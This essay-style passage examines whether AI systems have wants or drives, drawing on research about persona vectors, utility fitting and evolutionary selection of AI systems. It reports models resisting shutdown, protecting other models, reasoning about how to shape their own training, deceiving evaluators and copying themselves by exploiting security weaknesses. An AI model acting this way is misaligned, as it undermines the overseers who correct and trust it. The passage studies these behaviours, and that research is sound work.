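These numbers are invented, but experiments have produced similar results. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also expressed desires to harm people. When they changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. Marks and colleagues discuss one such pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls the misbehaviour that follows training on bad code. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. The training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the network could already produce, rather than created a new motive.

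### Whose goal it is

Even if the Assistant wants to help, the network that produces it may not want the same thing. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about this. In one extreme view, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant only because doing so serves its own goals. AI researchers call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In the opposite view, the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world, and it determines what the Assistant does without wanting any of it.

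A goal could also belong to neither of them. Suppose a network can produce one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another who knows nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. The whole system would then reliably hide information that the network contains, even though neither character lies.

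In an experiment that bears on the dispute, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, among the model's most preferred tasks in Anthropic's tests, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, among its least preferred. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

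The network was continuing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. In a person we would call this wishful thinking and take it as some evidence of a wish, but there are more mundane possible explanations for the network's behavior. The Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the network writes, or training may have made any text that leads toward a harmful task less likely. The comparison with the base model shows that the preference came from the later training and not directly from human writing.

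Whether a goal belongs to a character or to the network playing it matters less once the character can act. Unlike a character in a novel, a persona with access to a command line can delete real files. We can still test whose goal it is, in a practical sense, by having the same network play a different character. The goal should disappear if it belongs to the Assistant and persist if it belongs to the network.

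The persona account may also explain less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess without seeing any human games, so whatever goals they have can't come from imitated characters. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could give language models goals outside any persona. But they hadn't noticed their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training.

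### Fitting utilities to choices

A character can say it wants something even if its other choices don't fit that claim. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models' choices are consistent enough to come from a single set of values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model can favour whichever comes first.

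They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The difference between them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so we divide 1 by √2 and get 0.71. About 76% of the curve lies below 0.71, so the first outcome should win about 76% of the time. If its mean were 3, it should win about 98% of the time.

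A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the answers as well as possible. The predictions can't match well if the choices go round in circles, like those of the agent in the money pump. Random choices would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better than they predicted the choices of smaller models.

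The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes could predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Their results count against the idea that the answers are a jumble of repeated opinions, but imitation can also produce coherent answers. A network that has learned what a decent character would prefer will consistently rank a reduction in poverty above an asteroid strike, and a larger network should be better at predicting that character. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers suspect is because they were trained on much of the same text.

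Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, but they add that this aversion doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

### When the format changes

The most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format had forced the model to invent a preference. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using one answer scale with a neutral midpoint and one without. The model again favoured some countries when there was no midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair when there was one.

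Part of the explanation may be that Mazeika and colleagues' method of calculating exchange rates can turn a slight preference into a shocking rate. They fitted the utility of saving *N* lives as *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. Suppose *a* is only 0.1 for two countries, because the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Saving ten lives instead of one then adds just 0.23 to the utility. If *b* is 0.23 higher for one country, a single life there counts as much as ten in the other. Yet with variances of 1, the model would choose that country only about 56% of the time when the number of lives was the same in both.

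The neutral answers aren't decisive either, because developers train chatbots to say that all lives matter equally, and a model could learn to say this while still favouring some countries in practice. Keeping the neutral option but making the numbers unequal would help. A model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones should then be indifferent between saving one person in Japan and saving ten in the United States.

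Khan and colleagues found instability in other tests. When they reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions, or asked for a number instead of the full text, the responses of five leading models often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In a hiring exercise, a model's ratings of the same cover letters changed when the researchers told it to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, or to give its reasons first.

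Mazeika and colleagues had found more consistent preferences in their own checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed them inside long software logs. GPT-4o and its smaller version ranked the outcomes in much the same way each time. The two sets of findings are compatible if models have stable preferences between very different outcomes but choose according to the format in close cases. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't show that such tests are fundamentally invalid.

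### Choices that cost something

Stating a preference is easy when nothing depends on it. Animal researchers therefore look at what an animal will give up to get what it seems to want, as in the experiment where rats chose between sugar and brain stimulation. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) adapts this approach to several of Anthropic's models.

The researchers first asked each model what it would most like to talk about, using three wordings and collecting 100 answers to each. Then they built a virtual environment of four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's stated favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. They rearranged the rooms between sessions. After a tour, the model could move freely between the rooms, read letters or leave. In later conditions, the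 researchers attached costs and rewards to its choices.

The models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behavior, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. But in a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, and small changes that preserved the meaning still altered the answers. They remain unsure whether their methods measure wellbeing at all.

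The room test is better evidence than a questionnaire because the model has to keep acting to follow its preference. But a rat that gives up sugar loses real food, whereas these models gave up only currency in a text game. Role-play could also explain why the models' behaviour matched their words. A network that produces consistent characters will send a character who says she loves philosophy to the room with the philosophy letters.

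### Avoiding shutdown

In tests, some models have acted to avoid shutdown or changes to themselves. *The Week* reports this as a possible "survival drive", though Palisade Research, which ran some of the tests, said it had no robust explanation. There are at least four possible explanations: the models may be imitating characters who fear death, they may be trying to finish a task that shutdown would interrupt, they may be misreading ambiguous instructions, or training may have given them a lasting drive to keep running.

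In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. She begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 tricks a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it. She calls his version "wildly misleading".

Such stories may still affect the models, because they become training text. When someone wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say the goal was making paperclips. That is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and Anthropic's researchers find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged the model to pursue it. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining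 text and got a worse-behaved assistant. Descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. A model could acquire a fear of shutdown in the same way.

LawAI, which publishes commentary on law and AI, interprets the tests differently. It argues that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals strategically, they will by default use whatever strategies might succeed. On this reading, even a model with no fear of death would avoid shutdown because, as Bostrom argued, it can't finish its task once it is off.

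In an exchange in the Human Progress newsletter, one person cited the finding that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to. For those models, ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. The reply was that the same models comply perfectly in other set-ups, depending on wording and framing, which looks more like role-play than a stable drive. That is a good argument against a drive that operates in every situation. But hunger also depends on circumstances, since a full animal ignores food, so it matters which changes stop the behaviour. If two prompts differ only in tone, and shutdown would do the model the same harm under both, a drive is a poor explanation for the change in behaviour.

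Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this "peer preservation". The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Self-preservation alone wouldn't explain this behaviour, nor would trying to finish a task, unless the task required the other model. Learning from human writing could explain it, since people in stories often rescue each other.

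### Thinking about the next round of training

A model that wanted to keep its goals would have reason to care about training, which can change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research describe transcripts of routine tests that didn't mention training or future models. Occasionally, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

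Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. In their examples, the model seemed to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well throughout training to preserve its goals, and pursue them afterwards.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI has found that by the end of such training, models may reason at length about whether they are in a test and what the test rewards. Reasoning about what a grader rewards is not far from reasoning about how the grade will change the model. This is a hypothesis based on reading many transcripts, and imitation could still play a part, because a model can hardly reason about reinforcement without having learned what it is, and it learned that from human writing.

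OpenAI has reported the same kind of reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. Sometimes the model asked for an output to be excluded from training, or for its attempt to receive a negative reward. A system that wanted only reward would have no reason to ask for less of it. In other cases, the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Such written reasoning isn't enough to show that a model has a drive, because it doesn't always change what the model does.

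### Telling a copied pattern from a want

The four explanations of apparent self-preservation predict different behaviour when researchers change the situation.

| Explanation | The task is already finished | Clear orders to allow shutdown | A character who is calm about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a fear of death | May resist | Depends on the character | Complies |
| Finishing the task | Complies | May resist during the task | May resist during the task |
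| Ambiguous instructions | Complies | Complies | Depends on the instructions |
| A lasting drive | Tends to resist | Tends to resist | Tends to resist |

More than one explanation may be true of the same model, so researchers would need to combine these changes and also follow the model through training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If resistance to shutdown were already frequent before reinforcement learning and didn't increase, imitation would be the more likely source. If it increased because attempts that included it earned more reward, that would be evidence for a learned drive.

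Finding the source of the pattern wouldn't settle whether the pattern is a want. A woman who wants to be a doctor because her mother was one has copied her mother's ambition, but the ambition is still her own. Copying alone isn't evidence against a want in her or in the network, though someone could object, as with the sheepdogs, that she already had other wants and the network had none.

How the pattern affects behavior seems more important. An actor playing a thirsty man asks for water but may not drink it. Claude's remark about "our bodies" is similar, since the model does nothing to get sugar. So is the paperclip goal, which Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning before giving an ordinary helpful answer. These are copies of the way people talk about wanting. The preference for harmless tasks is different, because it appears in what the model chooses and refuses, and even in its predictions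 about a coin. If a desire is a disposition to act, a copied pattern that guides action this reliably comes close to being one. Under theories that require a learning signal or feeling, it would not be enough.

A copied pattern can also fall short of pursuing a goal, as Butlin noticed, when a network predicts a foolish act for a foolish character. For example, an agent looking for a lost file might write notes that read like a tragedy in which the hero's search fails. If the agent gives up with the file still within reach, it was following the story, but if it finds the file by a tedious method that a storyteller would leave out, it was pursuing the goal. Reinforcement learning that uses a program to check the result would reward only finding the file. A pattern that began as imitation could then persist because of what it achieves, and it would be hard to call it merely a copy.

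## Whether drives require natural selection

Language models learned from the writing of humans, who had to find food and avoid danger, but the models never had to do either. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019) that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an urge to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, human intelligence came with ambition because it evolved through competition to survive and reproduce, but a machine could be intelligent without being ambitious.

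Eric Drexler, an engineer who first became known for his work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025). It has four premises:

1. Animals have drives such as self-preservation because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them.
2. Natural selection didn't shape AI systems.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring drives with it.
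4. Nothing else in the making of an AI system gives it drives.

If all four claims are true, AI systems have no drives. Almost everyone accepts that natural selection gave animals their drives. Drexler argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce drives, because instrumental convergence, the usual argument for "AI drives", applies only to systems that already act on final goals.

### What training selects

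In evolution, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before it can breed leaves no offspring, so Drexler regards self-preservation as a precondition for everything else an animal can do. AI developers instead select weights, network designs, training procedures and data, and keep whatever makes a system better at its tasks. The system's own survival is not part of the training objective. Often it isn't clear what would survive. One product may start dozens of models for a brief task, and when many copies of a model share what they learn, that knowledge outlasts each copy.

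Drexler adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. The system only makes choices inside the game, so training doesn't strengthen a preference for starting one.

Persistence could still enter training indirectly. Suppose an agent working on a day-long task sometimes uses up its computing budget before it finishes, and earns no reward for those attempts. Training will then strengthen whatever behavior kept the other attempts going, such as saving some of the budget for later, even though nobody meant to reward persistence.

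The weakest premise is that only natural selection could give an AI system drives. The CoinRun agent kept heading right in level after level, and OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to side with the grader as its training went on. These tendencies came from training and persisted across situations, as drives do. They may still not be drives for some other reason, for instance because the systems feel nothing.

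Drexler grants much of this. He says that reinforcement learning, imitation of people and some design choices could lead a system to act in goal-directed or even self-preserving ways, and calls the result "contingent agency". In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. He now says outright that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and claims only that "foundational survival drives", which organise everything a creature does, don't emerge by default.

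This claim is more believable than the old title but less reassuring, because a craving for cocaine, which is not foundational in this sense, can still take over someone's life. Drexler answers that developers can correct contingent tendencies through training and design. Such correction largely worked for the CoinRun agent, but it would be harder with a model that has learned to please the grader.

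He also thinks the burden of proof favours him. His opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, he says, while he only has to show that some designs don't. That would prove that safe designs are possible, but not that companies will choose them, and many of the people he is answering are predicting which designs companies will choose.

### Dogs, cattle and chatbots

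Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and company, and cattle for docility and milk. Dogs keep puppy-like features into adulthood, and dairy cows give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to look after them. Developers likewise keep the AI systems that people find useful and pleasant. Drexler therefore worries less about AI systems that fight to survive than about ones that are too good at pleasing people, as social media feeds already are.

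The comparison with domesticated animals helps predict which wants selection would favour, but it is a poor argument that AI has no wants. A docile cow still gets hungry and looks for her calf. Cattle breeders, like sheepdog breeders, only redirected drives the animals already had.

A neural network starts from random weights, so unlike a dog, it has no wild ancestor. But Drexler points out that language models learn from text by people who value their own existence and pursue power, so the models copy patterns that evolved in humans. A model after pretraining is a little like the wolf. It can produce characters with every human want, and later training selects a tame one. Drexler distinguishes these copied patterns from real drives because they depend on context and training can change them. This looks like a difference of degree, since breeders also changed the wolf's drives, though over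 thousands of years.

### Variation, heredity and copying

The premise that natural selection didn't shape AI systems could also stop being true. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or living cells. Individuals must differ, some kinds must leave more offspring than others, and offspring must resemble their parents.

Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and 40 of them have a trait that helps them stay in use. If those 40 leave an average of 1.5 copies each and the other 60 leave one each, the next round has 60 systems with the trait and 60 without. The trait's share has risen from 40% to 50%, even if no system wants to be copied. At the same rates, it then rises to 60%, 69% and 77%, and is above 97% after ten rounds.

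An equation by the geneticist George Price separates selection from imperfect copying. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from it. If *z* is some feature of each system and *f* is the number of copies it leaves, then

change in average *z* = Cov(*f* / average *f*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to copy

The covariance, Cov, is positive when systems with more of the feature leave more copies. In the example, *z* is 1 for systems with the trait and 0 for the rest, and the average *f* is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.5/1.2 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is the rise from 40% to 50%. Suppose a fifth of the copies made from systems with the trait lose it. The last term is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, which cancels the rise, and the trait stays at 40% in every generation, so selection can make a trait more common only if copying is faithful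 enough.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the trait is. If customers copy obedient systems more often, obedience spreads.

### Who controls the copying

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that the likely result is selfish systems that seek power. Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, because those that don't will lose to their rivals, and he expects these agents to be deceptive and to have few scruples. Animals mostly help relatives or others who may return the favour, and he doubts that either reason would lead advanced AI systems to treat people well.

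The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and dogs became gentler. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that covers breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated on this definition, because people decide which ones to build and release.

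Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI. They also think that competition between companies need not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punish carelessness. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

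But customers may not notice the trait they are selecting, whereas everyone notices when a plane crashes. Darwin called it *unconscious selection* when people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. Suppose some versions of a companion chatbot make their users feel guilty about leaving. Those users cancel less often, so the company runs more copies of these versions and bases the next version on them. The trait spreads because it keeps the chatbot in use, even though people control the copying at every step.

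An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is fair, but if the system had become selfish through imitation or training, hiding its selfishness could keep breeders from selecting against it.

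In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without people directing it. They expect breeders to lose control. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

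This can happen fast. Suppose a security program deletes half of the unauthorised copies that have a trait that hides them and 99% of the rest, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. If one copy in a thousand has the trait at the start, about 5% have it after one round and 71% after two. The example assumes that systems are already copying themselves without permission, so it shows why escape would be hard to reverse, but not that systems under full human control will escape.

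Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding sheep for wool doesn't make them better at getting out of a field, but selecting AI systems for intelligence could make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. This difference from farm animals is real, but the ability to escape isn't a motive for escaping. A border collie clever enough to open a gate stays in the yard unless it wants something on the other side.

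Boudry replied to the biologists in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and then in a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published their paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the biologists had overstated how close it is. He also found it odd that most people who worry about AI rely on instrumental convergence rather than natural selection, which has actually produced selfish and aggressive creatures.

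Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that people can judge a complicated AI system only by how it behaves in tests, so breeders may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't cause this copying, but think the copying makes a move to open competition possible.

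### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. His main objection is that the word "goal" covers two very different things. He argues that the goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that hold in every context and go with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, while the goals of digital systems are narrow, context-dependent targets that someone has programmed.

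Trained networks don't fit this division well. Nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to go right, and its tendency to do so held across thousands of levels, but it had no sense of self. Evolved drives can also vary with context, as hunger does.

Boudry argues that language models in use show only the appearance of deception. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring, so the genes for the pattern become more common. He says that those genes have an "interest" in the outcome, although they have no mind. Language models in use have no similar interest, because fooling a user doesn't affect how common their weights become.

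This is true of a single conversation, but in training, an answer that fools the grader earns reward, and the weights change to make such answers more likely. If a company keeps the model that its users prefer and trains the next one on that model's conversations, how well a model flatters users can also affect which models exist later. These are feedback loops of the kind Boudry asks for, even though people run them.

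Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how near the danger is, which depends partly on the particular system. In a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking five things: whether a system can create new copies, whether its prompts, memories or code carry over to them, whether these can change, whether anything favours some variants over others, and whether the system has access to outside tools and computers. If a company copied the notes of its most successful software agents to new ones and let the agents edit them, it would already have variation, heredity and selection, with people doing only the copying.

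### Language models that reproduce

Copying a language model's weights exactly produces no variation, so it is not enough for models to evolve without a breeder. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built very small models that reproduce less exactly. Each model writes out a text that serves as its genome. The text contains a program for training a new model, which learns to write out the same text. Errors in the writing act as mutations. The experiment ran in a sealed environment that supplied the computing power.

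Hintze followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 had mutations, all lethal, because almost any random change to a program stops it from working. When he added text that the program ignores, a harmless mutation appeared there and passed to later generations.

He then started a population of 100 from a deliberately bad copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same computing budget, so those that trained with less computation could produce more offspring. Those that copied accurately had more offspring that worked. The population nearly failed, with only 7 to 12 working models in some early generations. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every surviving model had both.

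In an earlier attempt, Hintze picked parents by speed alone. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring was so fast that it took 99 of the 100 places. None of those offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

The successful population evolved to copy itself well, but nothing in the experiment suggests that any of the models wanted to reproduce. Accurate copiers left more descendants, as an efficient virus does. So natural selection can act on language models without giving them drives. In his account of animal preferences, Spurrett expects preferences to evolve in creatures with several needs and many possible actions. These models had only one thing to do, which may be why selection didn't give them drives.

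Another line did evolve more complicated behaviour. Its genome included a controller for a simple game in which it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze kept the offspring with the best scores, and after 107 steps the controller played perfectly, using a small memory. But this was breeding rather than natural selection, because he chose what to score. Anything he didn't select for decayed. For example, in a separate line that carried 100 facts, the models could answer only 84 of the questions about them after 300 steps.

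Hintze also let models inherit their parents' weights directly, with random changes. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, but twelve survived because a mutation disabled the step that made mutations. Their offspring were then perfect copies, which never broke but could no longer evolve. Unlike any organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, and selection for accurate copying may favor this.

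The last test used a real language model, though one of the smallest available. A new model trained on its parent's output learned to copy the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. The process took about two days on a powerful rented processor. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card, and concludes that large, capable models are not about to evolve this way. His results are good evidence against evolution by random error, but weaker evidence about systems that change their successors on purpose.

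### AIs that design their successors

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist, models that case mathematically. In his model, AI systems design their descendants, and people decide how much computing power each design gets, which is the design's fitness. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor quite unlike itself. Harris therefore replaces the usual landscape of neighbouring genotypes with an endlessly branching tree of programs.

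In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. If each AI can think of only one successor and it is always slightly worse, fitness falls in every generation. Long-run success depends on how good a system's descendants are at designing good successors. Suppose system A triples its share of computing in the first round, but its descendants only hold steady after that. System B holds steady in the first round, and its descendants double their share in each later round. After four rounds, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 8.

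Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. This is good for people only if they reward real usefulness. Suppose one design has a real usefulness of 6, while another has a usefulness of 5 but deceives its evaluators into adding 3, so people give them computing in the ratio 6 to 8. If both designs copy themselves faithfully and start equally common, the deceptive one has about 95% of the total after ten rounds. When deception adds to fitness in this way, selection favours both capability and deception.

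He suggests allocating computing by performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgement. This should help against flattery, but automatic tests have loopholes too. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find that when agents generate and test variants of themselves against a wrong target, a larger search only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, but it favours whatever makes a lineage grow, which may not be what people want.

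Boudry and Friederich argued that superintelligent systems would plan their own evolution and so wouldn't be subject to blind selection. Harris's model shows that planning doesn't remove selection. Every system in the model designs its successors deliberately, yet deceptive lineages still spread, whether or not any of them planned to.

### What selection between systems could add

Training and selection between systems can favour different behaviour, even when nobody makes a mistake. Training usually rewards an agent for how well it does a task, whereas selection depends on how many copies each kind of system leaves.

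In an example of Lo and Zhao's basic model, each agent offers one of two services. Every month all the customers want the same service, and 70% of the time it is the first. Agents that offer the service customers want leave two copies, and the others leave none. Training an agent to succeed as often as possible would make it always offer the first service. But a lineage of such agents disappears in the first month that customers want the second, so it has about a 1 in 70 chance of lasting a year. A lineage in which 70% of agents offer the first service and 30% the second grows by about 9% a month in the long run. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which many agents make the choice that looks worse.

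Selection could also preserve traits that no task rewards, such as the chatbot's habit of making users feel guilty. It acts on everything that passes from one version to the next, including notes and prompts, and its effects can build up over many versions without anyone intending them. Drexler is right that a system's survival isn't part of the training objective, but selection between systems depends partly on survival.

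If people go on copying systems according to how well they do their tasks, this selection will mostly have the same effect as training. It would add most if a system's own actions affected how many copies of it there were. Such a system would need computing power, money to pay for it and a way to avoid deletion, and which need was most urgent would change from day to day. These conditions are much like those in which Spurrett expects animals to evolve preferences. Over many generations, selection could favour systems that weigh these needs against one another whatever task they are doing, and a state that did this would resemble hunger in many ways.
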